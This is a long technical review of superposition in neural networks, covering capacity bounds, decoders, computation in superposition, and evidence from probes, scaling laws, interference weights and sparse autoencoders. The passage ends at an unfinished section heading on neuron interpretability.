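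A bigger problem is that a language model probably has many features present at once. If it has 100,000 features, each present with probability p = 0.001, about 100 are present on a typical token. Inputs with a single feature hardly ever occur, so L_1 no longer dominates the loss. Packing can still work if the small overlaps mostly cancel. With randomly chosen directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 features with a value of 1 produce interference of about √(100/4096), or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1.

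For features that are either 0 or 1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with a suitable bias, can identify exactly which features are present. In d dimensions with n features, this works for every combination of up to roughly √d features if the directions are well spread out. If the features occur at random, it works with high probability for up to roughly d/log n of them. For example, with 50 features in 25 dimensions and every pair of directions overlapping by 1/7 in absolute value, the readout is guaranteed to be correct for any three features, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example in which it is correct for six. Since training penalises average error, a network can fail on a few unlucky combinations and still have a low loss. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

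**A nonlinear readout.** This premise depends on what the loss counts. If the loss scored only the feature that is present, a linear network could store any number of features in one dimension by giving them all the direction 1. A feature that occurred alone would be reconstructed correctly, and the false readings for the other features would not add to the loss. Toy models trained on losses of this kind do pack dozens of features into two dimensions without a ReLU.

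I don't think this undermines the argument as it applies to language models, where a false reading usually matters. A model that picked up a false signal for French whenever it read about dogs would make worse predictions. If a later step avoids the problem by choosing the strongest reading, that step is nonlinear.

MLP neurons satisfy the premise, but an attention head copies its value vectors linearly. It therefore copies interference along with the signal to later tokens, where an MLP may or may not remove it.

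The threshold of 4/7 has no direct meaning for a language model, which only has to predict the next token rather than reconstruct every feature as the toy network does. A language model's loss is not a sum of squared errors, and a feature that is crucial in one context may be useless in another.

The same comparison applies more generally. Let a be the average increase in next-token loss when a feature is present but the model has dropped it, and let c be the average increase when two packed features are present together. If the feature is present with probability p and both features are present with probability q, dropping the feature raises the average loss by pa and packing it raises the average loss by qc. Packing therefore gives a lower loss if q/p is less than a/c. For independent, equally common features, q/p equals p, so packing is better if the features are rare enough, whatever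 the values of a and c. This assumes that the feature is useful and that the model can filter out interference when only one of the two is present. It also leaves out the resources needed to compute the feature.

Training doesn't always find the arrangement with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one shape to another, so for the pentagon experiment they trained each network several times and kept the best result. McGrath found that near a switch between regimes, the best solution can be reached from far fewer starting points than a worse one.

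## How much can be packed, and whether a layer can compute with it

The loss calculation explains why a network would pack rare features, but not how many it can fit. That depends mostly on how many features are present at once. A layer can also fit far fewer features if it has to compute with them and not just hold them.

### The smallest possible overlap

Suppose a layer stores n features in m dimensions, with n larger than m and every feature direction scaled to length one. Shi and colleagues derive a minimum for the overlap from the matrix WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products of all pairs of directions:

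1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the matrix sum to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.
2. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal to n/m, which gives n²/m.
3. The diagonal accounts for n of this. At least n(n − m)/m is left for the n(n − 1) entries that compare two different features.
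4. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of the average squared overlap, so

max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This is the *Welch bound*. For the three colours in a plane it is 1/2, which is the overlap between directions at 120 degrees. For 65,536 features in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1 8B's residual stream, or sixteen features per axis, it is about 0.015. Adding more features hardly raises the bound, which never exceeds 1/√m, or 0.0156 here.

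Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.0156 too, so on average they are almost as good as the best possible arrangement. The worst of the two billion pairs would overlap by about 0.1. The tight frames that Ivanov and colleagues found in toy models reach the minimum total overlap within each block, but a network would gain little from such precision in a space this large. If a network can tolerate overlaps of 0.1, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

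### How interference adds up

Small overlaps matter because many features can be present at once. Suppose k features are present, each with a value of 1. If their directions are random, each adds a positive or negative amount of about 1/√m to the reading for any other feature. Amounts with random signs partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(k/m). For 100 features in 4,096 dimensions, this gives the earlier figure of 0.16. If all the signs agreed, the sum would be k/√m, or about 1.6, which is larger than the signal of 1.

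Suppose the next layer counts a feature as present if its reading is above 1/2. With Gaussian noise of 0.16, an absent feature passes this threshold about 0.07% of the time. There are more than 65,000 absent features, so about 45 of them would pass on a typical token, alongside the 100 that are present. The expected number of false readings falls to about 0.2 with only 50 features present and rises to about 770 with 200. Doubling the number of stored features while keeping 100 present only doubles the number of false readings. The number of features present at once therefore limits storage far more than the size of the dictionary does.

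### What different decoders need

The best linear decoder recovered only two thirds of the variance of the three colours, however rare they were. Shi and colleagues consider two features that are either 0 or 1 and point in opposite directions in one dimension. They calculate that a linear decoder recovers only half of the variance, while a ReLU decoder recovers 99% when p is 0.01.

Linear decoders do even worse in the larger example by this measure. A feature that is present on 100 of every 65,536 tokens has a variance of only about 0.0015, because it is nearly always zero. The interference in its reading has a variance of 0.024, sixteen times as much, so always guessing the feature's average would give a lower squared error than using the reading directly. The best linear decoder shrinks the readings to about a sixteenth of their size and leaves about fifteen sixteenths of the variance unexplained.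 Applying a threshold to the same reading, however, separates most present features from most absent ones.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask for a small error in absolute terms instead. One fixed linear map has to recover every feature to within ε, for every input with at most k nonzero features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order

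k² log n / ε²

is enough, and that no arrangement can do it with a width of smaller order than

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed, but the width has to grow almost as fast as the square of k. The proof of this lower limit on the width relies on two facts: the product of the reading directions and the feature directions must be close to the identity matrix, and such a matrix must have high rank. The proof requires ε to be below 1/2 and k to grow no faster than log n. A language model with a hundred active features may well be outside that range.

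The k² term comes from requiring the readout to succeed on every input, including those where the interference terms all have the same sign and add up to k/√m. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that a given set of active features be readable with high probability, and a width of order k log n is then enough. This weaker requirement is closer to the one a language model has to meet, and the result matches what Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for a ReLU readout when features occur at random.

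A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input can do better still. Among the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, *basis pursuit* picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the feature directions are random, it can recover every set of k features exactly from about k log(n/k) dimensions.

| Decoder | Width needed | With k = 100 and n = 65,536, ignoring constants | Guarantee |
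|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n | 110,000 | Small error on every combination |
| One linear map | k log n | 1,100 | Small error on a given combination, with high probability |
| Basis pursuit | k log(n/k) | 650 | Exact values on every combination |

The first figure is larger than the number of features, so in this example giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer dimensions than relying on the worst-case guarantee. The other two figures are well below 4,096. But basis pursuit is mainly useful to researchers, because a transformer layer can't search through lists of features for every token. It does one round of dot products and applies one nonlinearity.

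Specifying which 100 of 65,536 features are present takes about 1,075 bits, far fewer than the 32,768 bits that 4,096 numbers with 256 distinguishable values each can hold. The difficulty is extracting that information with the simple operations a network has.

### When neurons do the work

The axes don't matter for any of these storage results, but they do in an MLP's hidden layer. If two features share a neuron, they also share its threshold, so one feature can switch on a computation meant for the other.

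Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, so that h = ReLU(Wx). When features were common, each neuron in the trained network responded to a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons responded to several. A privileged basis thus encouraged features to line up with neurons, but the gain from packing in more features could outweigh this effect.

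That network only had to reproduce its input. In another experiment, the network had to output the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. This takes two neurons per feature if no neurons are shared, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). As the features became rarer, the neurons again went from one feature each to several, so the network computed the absolute values of more features than it could have with a separate pair of neurons for each.

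It did this partly by cancelling errors. Suppose one neuron responds to both French and dogs and raises the output for French. A text about dogs would then wrongly raise the French output, but a second neuron that responds to dogs can lower it again. The second neuron doesn't have to cancel the error exactly, because the output ReLU turns any negative result into zero.

### Why computing takes more room than storing

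Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show why computing new features is harder than representing them. Their task is to compute n′ logical ANDs, each of which is 1 when two particular input features are both present. For every possible order of these ANDs, some setting of the weights must make the network output them in that order. Specifying one of the n′! orders takes about n′ log n′ bits, which the weights must hold. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At four bits per weight, this requires a matrix of about 2,150 by 2,150.

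In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs a width of at least order √(n′ log n′) to compute n′ arbitrary ANDs. This limit holds even if the network is allowed to fail on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is less than half. Storing n′ features when only a few are present takes a width of order log n′. The number of features a layer can hold is therefore exponential in its width, while the number of arbitrary ANDs it can compute is less than quadratic.

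Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with √n′ log n′ neurons. It makes no errors if at most two inputs are present. So neurons can compute in superposition, with far more ANDs than neurons.

Kaarel Hänni and colleagues found an even simpler construction, described by Shi and colleagues, for a network that must compute the AND of every pair of input features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of them are present. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both.

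For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature is connected to each neuron with a probability of 5%. Any two features then share about 25 neurons. If only French and dogs are present, all of their shared neurons have the value 1, so the average over those neurons is 1. If French is present with music but not dogs, only the shared neurons also connected to music are active, about 5% of them, so the average is about 0.05. The layer can therefore provide nearly 500,000 ANDs with 10,000 neurons. But if French is present with ten unrelated features and not dogs, the average rises to about 0.5, and it is no longer clear whether French and dogs are both present.

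With a fixed number of active features, the exact theorem requires the width to grow only like (log n)⁸ if each input has its own axis, and roughly like √n if the inputs are already in superposition. The second case applies to an MLP that reads from a residual stream in superposition. Both growth rates describe very large n. At a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the guarantee is of no practical use at that size.

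A width of √n for about n²/2 ANDs seems to fall below Adler and Shavit's lower limit. The two results are compatible because computing all pairs is a single task with a short description, whereas an arbitrary list of ANDs has to be stored in the weights. It is unclear which task is the better model of language. Grammar may have some of the regularity of the all-pairs task, but a list of capital cities is more like an arbitrary list of ANDs.

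Hänni and colleagues also prove that MLPs with suitable random weights make every pairwise AND readable, with an error of about 1/√m. Finding an AND with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it. One also has to show that later layers use it.

### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training produces them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of circuits for the all-pairs AND task, distinguishes *computation in superposition*, which means computing with features already stored in superposition, from *compressed computation*, which means doing more computations than there are neurons.

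Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute with features in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons, and its task was to compute the ReLU of 100 rare features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network wrote the 100 features into a residual stream along fixed random directions that overlapped slightly, so the stream itself leaked a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. If f is the list of feature values, the task was equivalent to computing

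ReLU(f) + Mf

where M contains the unwanted overlaps. The network could lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mf, which has nothing to do with computing extra ReLUs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a model they had first trained with the overlaps and then trained further without them. The advantage was largest for a moderate amount of mixing. Their curves come from single training runs and they don't have a complete account of the mechanism, but the result at zero is hard to explain if the network was really computing 100 functions.

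Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then kept the clean task and changed the loss, as Shi and colleagues report. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With higher powers of the error, it handled all of them about equally well. This makes sense because a higher power favours many small errors over a few large ones. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1/2 under squared error, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power.

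In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In a test of this code, copying one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another switched the strongest output to the other feature in every pair tried. Compression reduced the network's outputs to about 81% of their correct size on average.

So training can produce compressed computation, but whether it does depends on the loss. The task matters too, since squared error was enough to make neurons share features in the 2022 absolute-value task. Language models are trained on neither squared error nor its square, and it would be premature to conclude from either experiment what their MLPs do.

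### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

Linda Linsefors, who has worked on the theory of computation in superposition, thinks that language models mostly don't compute this way. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (27 November 2026), she gives four reasons to expect something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Her claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with room to spare would not need compression anywhere.

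**Too much noise.** If features were in superposition everywhere, she argues, interference would cause too much noise. Some of the background is in Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which calculates how many small circuits fit into one large network. Let the large network have m neurons per layer, let each of T circuits need s neurons per layer, and let z circuits be active at a time. The typical noise, relative to a signal of 1, is then about

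(s/m) √(zT)

Signals from active circuits leak into neurons that belong to inactive circuits, and in the next layer some of this signal returns to the active circuits as noise. The formula includes T because the weights of all T circuits are in the network even when most of the circuits are idle. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so toy models with a single hidden layer don't capture them.

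16,384 neurons can hold 4,096 four-neuron circuits that share no neurons. If the noise can be at most 0.1 and ten circuits are active at once, superposition raises this to about 16,800, ignoring constants. With a hundred active circuits, it allows only about 1,700, fewer than without sharing. The noise argument is therefore strongest if many circuits are active on each token.

This noise may be specific to the hand-built design, which has no residual stream and assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. A trained network might let related circuits share neurons so that the interference does little harm or even helps. Adler and Shavit's layers can be chained to any depth without accumulating errors, but this only partly answers the problem, because allowing k active inputs increases the size of their design by a factor of about k2ᵏ log n, and k2ᵏ is already 10,240 for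 ten active inputs. The possibility that training finds something better than the known designs is harder to dismiss.

**The residual stream needs compression more.** This is probably her most secure reason. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its axes, so it would be heavily overcrowded even if each neuron computed exactly one feature. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make the related point that even when the features on both sides are perfectly clean, passing them through the narrow stream adds interference to the connections between them.

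But packing features into neurons may still be useful, even if the need is greater elsewhere. A model at full capacity presumably has more useful things to compute than it has neurons, so it still has to either drop some features or pack them. Packing is less attractive in neurons if errors spread to later layers, because that makes it more harmful for two features to occur together. This reason alone doesn't show whether the harm is large enough to rule packing out.

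A network could clean up the noise with error correction, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. The deep version of Hänni and colleagues' construction alternates computing layers with correcting layers, which doubles the depth. It needs a width of about n^(2/3)k² to imitate a circuit of width n with at most k active features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width m built this way can therefore imitate a circuit wider than itself only if k is below m^(1/6). For a width of 4,096, that means fewer than four active features.

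*Rotations in Superposition* also shows this tradeoff in a worked example of small circuits that share a large network's neurons. Each circuit has an indicator for whether it is on, which is spread over several pairs of neurons to resist noise. Adding more copies of the indicator would have broken the rule that no two circuits share more than one neuron.

However, some error correction takes little extra computation. In the toy models, the ReLU and slightly negative bias remove small interference without an extra layer, but they can't remove interference as large as the signal. Linsefors's reason is therefore convincing for precise computation over many layers, but less so where approximate answers are enough.

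Linsefors's remaining reason is empirical. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues including Linsefors, splits the weights of a small language model into subcomponents using a method called VPD. According to Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the work, each subcomponent carries out a small part of what the model has learned, and only a small fraction are needed for any one input. Linsefors notes that there are fewer "alive" MLP subcomponents, those the method finds a use for, than MLP neurons. If the neurons were computing in superposition, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons.

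Only this one of the four reasons rests on a trained language model, and the evidence comes from one small model and one method. A method that looks for a few simple parts might merge circuits that often occur together or overlook very rare ones, and superposition is most likely for rare features. A low count also doesn't show that each neuron has a separate function, since a subcomponent can be spread over many neurons. In Lecomte and colleagues' experiments, features shared neurons even when there were enough for each feature to have its own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

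### Can a model know more facts than it has neurons?

Linsefors also addresses the objection that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that an MLP can store F facts using on the order of F log F weights, the best rate that information theory allows. They calculate the weights from a formula, without training. Adler and Shavit's lower limit also has the form F log F, and for the same reason, since an arbitrary list has to be stored somewhere.

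Capacity therefore depends on the number of weights, which is far larger than the number of neurons. An MLP with 16,384 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 axes has about 134 million weights in its two matrices. Even if each fact took a hundred weights, the MLP could hold over a million facts, or about eighty per neuron.

Each neuron would have to contribute to many facts, but it could still stand for a single concept. For example, a neuron for British scientists could contribute to thousands of facts about different people, and each fact would come from a combination of such neurons. These neurons are in superposition if each fact counts as a feature, but they need not be if only the concepts count. Linsefors doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, and this example gives that view some support because the answer depends on how a feature is defined.

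## Evidence that trained networks pack features

Researchers have no list of a language model's features, so they can't directly check whether the features outnumber the dimensions. Instead, they look for consequences of packing. Most of the evidence concerns the residual stream, and the evidence about MLP neurons is older and weaker.

### Word pairs in early MLP layers

Early evidence about neurons came from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained *sparse probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from at most k neurons. A probe with k = 1 should detect a feature that has its own neuron, whereas the probe should improve as k grows if the feature is spread across several neurons. They tested more than 100 features on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, reading the neurons' activations after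 the nonlinearity.

In early layers, word pairs such as "social security" seemed to have no neuron of their own. The neurons that responded to the pair also responded to many unrelated word sequences, and only a combination of neurons identified it. For example, if three neurons responded to "social security" and each also responded independently to 1% of all other word pairs, any one of them would be a poor detector, but only one other pair in a million would activate all three. A few thousand neurons could therefore distinguish far more than a few thousand word pairs.

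The weights were further evidence of packing. Toy models that pack features have large weights and negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues used this pattern to infer from the weights of the Pythia models that the first quarter of the MLP layers packs features much more than the rest. In the middle layers, broader features such as "this is Python code" seemed to have dedicated neurons.

This evidence directly concerns MLP neurons, but it doesn't show that a layer holds more features than neurons. The probes covered about 100 features, and even the smallest of these models has 2,048 neurons per layer. It is also debatable whether a word pair is a single feature or a combination of features, as it was for stored facts.

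A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. Neurons with random weights would presumably respond to odd mixtures of word sequences too, so a result like the one for "social security" is more convincing if the same probes do clearly worse on an untrained copy of the model.

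### Does the loss fall with width as packing predicts?

Larger language models make better predictions, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that packing explains part of this curve. They used a version of the 2022 toy model with 10,240 features of unequal frequency and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and controlled how much the network packed by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay led to weak packing. Reversing it, so that training pushed each feature direction towards length one, made the network store nearly all the features.

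With weak packing, a network with m dimensions stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this total is roughly proportional to

Σ_{i>m} 1/i^α ≈ m^(1−α) / (α − 1)

The improvement therefore depends on the data. If α is 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%.

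With strong packing, the network drops almost no features, and the loss comes from interference. In a layer of width m, the overlap between two directions is typically about 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it is proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. This held for very different frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues measured the exponent on 1/m as 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law and linearly, respectively. The loss fell faster than 1/m only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

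"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" studies real language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. In the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's hidden dimension. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of 1/m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent calculated from the published Chinchilla scaling law is 0.88 ± 0.06.

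The exponents are close to the prediction, but the overlaps are weak evidence. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the directions must overlap unless the model leaves most tokens out, and random directions would give the same 1/m. The measurement therefore shows that the models give nearly every token a direction, as expected, since they must be able to output every token.

The exponent of the loss is more informative, but packing isn't the only possible explanation for it. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from processing in those layers falls at a similar rate. They also cite other theories that predict a loss proportional to 1/m, though they consider these less applicable to language models. Their toy model also packed strongly only with reversed weight decay, while language models seem to do so without it. They suggest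 the loss function may explain this difference, but they didn't test this.

All of these measurements concern the end of the residual stream, from which the model computes its next-token scores, and none of them covers MLP neurons.

### Connections that can only do harm

Turner and colleagues found more direct evidence in a model small enough to examine connection by connection. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 axes.

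The simplest path through this model goes directly from a token's embedding to the next-token scores. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the embedding matrix gives a table of how much each current token adds to the score of each possible next token. The table has about 16.8 million entries, but they are all computed through the same 256 axes, so its rank is at most 256 and training can't set the entries independently. Strengthening a useful connection therefore also changes others, and the resulting unwanted connections are called *interference weights*. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had already studied them in toy models.

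In the clearest example, the token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to "utions", a token that never follows it in the training data. This connection worsens any prediction it affects, but it does little damage in practice because the other paths through the model outweigh it. The model still correctly predicts "E" after "IN" to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE.

The features in this example are tokens, so the evidence doesn't depend on any method for finding features. The example shows that training leaves harmful connections in place when they have little effect on the loss, as expected if the connections are a by-product of packing.

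To find out how common such connections are, Turner and colleagues rewrote the whole model as connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and next-token scores. This gave 331 million connections, over a hundred times the number of parameters. They estimated how much each connection affects the model's output, then removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% of the connections raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

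They also measured how the loss changed when they removed individual connections, using a random sample of 7,765. About 48% of the connections were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful, although many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In total, the helpful connections lowered the loss by about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

The model saw only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections. The same phenomenon may occur in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had not tested whether those connections were harmful.

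These results are again about the residual stream. Turner and colleagues replaced the model's 1,024 MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate an MLP. They did this because they expected the neurons to be polysemantic, so the experiment doesn't test that expectation.

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Overlap between tokens is not very surprising. The claim that models pack abstract features, such as "this text is French", is more interesting, and most of the evidence for it comes from sparse autoencoders.

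Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the output of an SAE into a count of features. Let p_i be the share of the SAE's total activation that belongs to feature i, over a large sample of inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active features give an F of 4. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by the number of dimensions gives the paper's measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than it can store without interference.

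The measure worked well on toy models. In 100 networks that represented 20 features with five neurons, its values from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the weights. It was also low where theory predicts little superposition, at about 12 effective features for small transformers that reversed short sequences and 10 for ones that sorted them. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these models to fewer dimensions than that, the models failed instead of packing their features, probably because such tasks need most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse.

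Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features in Pythia-70M was highest for the second MLP. Their paper gives two figures for it, 5,600 and 10,000, or about 11 and 20 for each of the MLP's 512 output dimensions. The paper calls these dimensions neurons, but they are not the neurons of the hidden layer. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure for comparisons and not as a literal count, because it depends on how the sparse autoencoder is trained. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder's dictionary.

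**Random networks.** In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs need a trained network to find interpretable features. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models and of copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled SAE feature and used it to judge where the feature was active. In the larger models, these judgments scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

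An SAE trained on a random network may be correctly finding packed tokens rather than inventing features. Each token is absent from most positions in a text, so tokens are sparse features, and even random embeddings give them overlapping directions. Multiplying a sum of feature directions by a random matrix changes the directions but leaves the feature values the same. Heap and colleagues discuss both this explanation and the possibility that random networks add sparse structure of their own, but they don't settle which matters more.

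Either way, finding many interpretable features in the residual stream doesn't show that training put them there. Still, most SAE features in the random networks responded to one token or a few, at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features would. A useful next step would be to calculate F for a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, to see how many of the trained model's 11 or 20 features per dimension come from training.

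**Features that SAEs miss.** In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors. They built the vectors from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and set each SAE to the correct number of features. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

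This is a hard test because basis pursuit needs about k log(n/k) dimensions, which is about 100 here, and the test had barely enough. But TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK found 43% of the features and the other designs found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is a problem for anyone using SAEs to study superposition because, according to the theory, rare features are the ones most worth packing.

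**Directions that stay near their random start.** In a second experiment, on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. Each direction in a restricted SAE had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
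| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one SAE feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, a direction can change considerably and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. Suppose d is the starting direction and w is a real feature direction perpendicular to it. The vector 0.8d + 0.6w is allowed, and its cosine with w is 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with w. The restricted SAEs could therefore learn a good deal about the real features.

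Keeping the directions completely fixed is a cleaner control, and it lowered some scores. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But the score for detecting concepts could still match an ordinary SAE's, at 0.70. So an SAE has to learn the right directions to do well on some of these tests, but it can pass others mainly by having a large enough dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

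They had also noticed that the directions in ordinary SAEs tend to stay near their starting values. This supports the mundane explanation for the close matches McCann found between autoencoders trained on different copies of Pythia.

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, and the dictionary for Gemma had 73,728 entries. A large number of interpretable entries, such as the twelve million from Claude 3 Sonnet, therefore doesn't measure how many features the model has. These controls weaken the evidence for how many abstract features the residual stream holds, but they don't affect the results about tokens. None of the controls involved SAEs trained on MLP neurons.

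### Are packed networks easier to fool?

An adversarial attack is a small change to the input, chosen to cause a large change in the output. Packing should make such attacks easier. In the toy model, the reading for feature i is

Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j

If all the directions are perpendicular and have length one, only x_i affects this reading, so an attacker who can change the input by a vector of length δ can change the reading by at most δ. If the directions overlap, the attacker can also use the other features, changing each in proportion to its overlap with feature i. The largest possible change is then

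δ √(Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²)

This is about 1.6δ for five features in a pentagon and 4δ for sixteen evenly spread features per dimension. These figures are upper limits for the output, because the ReLU and the biases can block part of the attack. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition appeared in their trained toy models.

If the same is true of larger networks, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, including simple networks and ResNet-18, by training them on images altered by increasingly strong attacks. The result depended on the task and the size of the network. With two classes of image, the effective number of features rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Networks with eight hidden neurons lost features on every task,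 while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the late layers rose to as much as four times the original.

These results contradict the prediction that resistance to attacks always comes with fewer features, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that packing causes vulnerability. A network with spare dimensions can add features without overlap, so a rise in F is not a rise in superposition until F exceeds the number of dimensions. The networks that gained features were wide ones with easy tasks, which are the most likely to have spare dimensions. Training on attacks can also change which features a network uses, not just how it stores them.

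Some results fit neither account. In several cases, for example, mild attacks during training increased the number of features while stronger ones reduced it. The feature counts also come from SAEs, which have the problems described above, and image classifiers may differ from language models. A better test would change the amount of packing directly, perhaps with the reversed weight decay that Liu and colleagues used, and then measure how easy the network is to fool.

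## What happens when neurons are read directly

The evidence for superposition comes mostly from the residual stream. MLP neurons differ because the architecture gives them privileged axes, so each neuron might represent something on its own. By 2023 most interpretability researchers had concluded that neurons were poor units to study. In 2026 several groups re-examined them with newer models and better tools and found that most of the neurons they examined were interpretable.

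### The case against neurons in 2023

The original example of superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. They and several colleagues described this as superposition in *Zoom In* (2020). InceptionV1 also had a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

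Neurons in language models looked just as hard to interpret. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had neurons from a small one-layer model rated on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI study used language models to explain the neurons of a language model and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay in which he takes back much of what he had concluded from such evidence.

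Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because of these scores. But a neuron can also score low because of how it was rated. A rater who sees only the texts that activate a neuron will struggle if the neuron's meaning lies in what it adds to the output.

### Circuits shrink in the right coordinates

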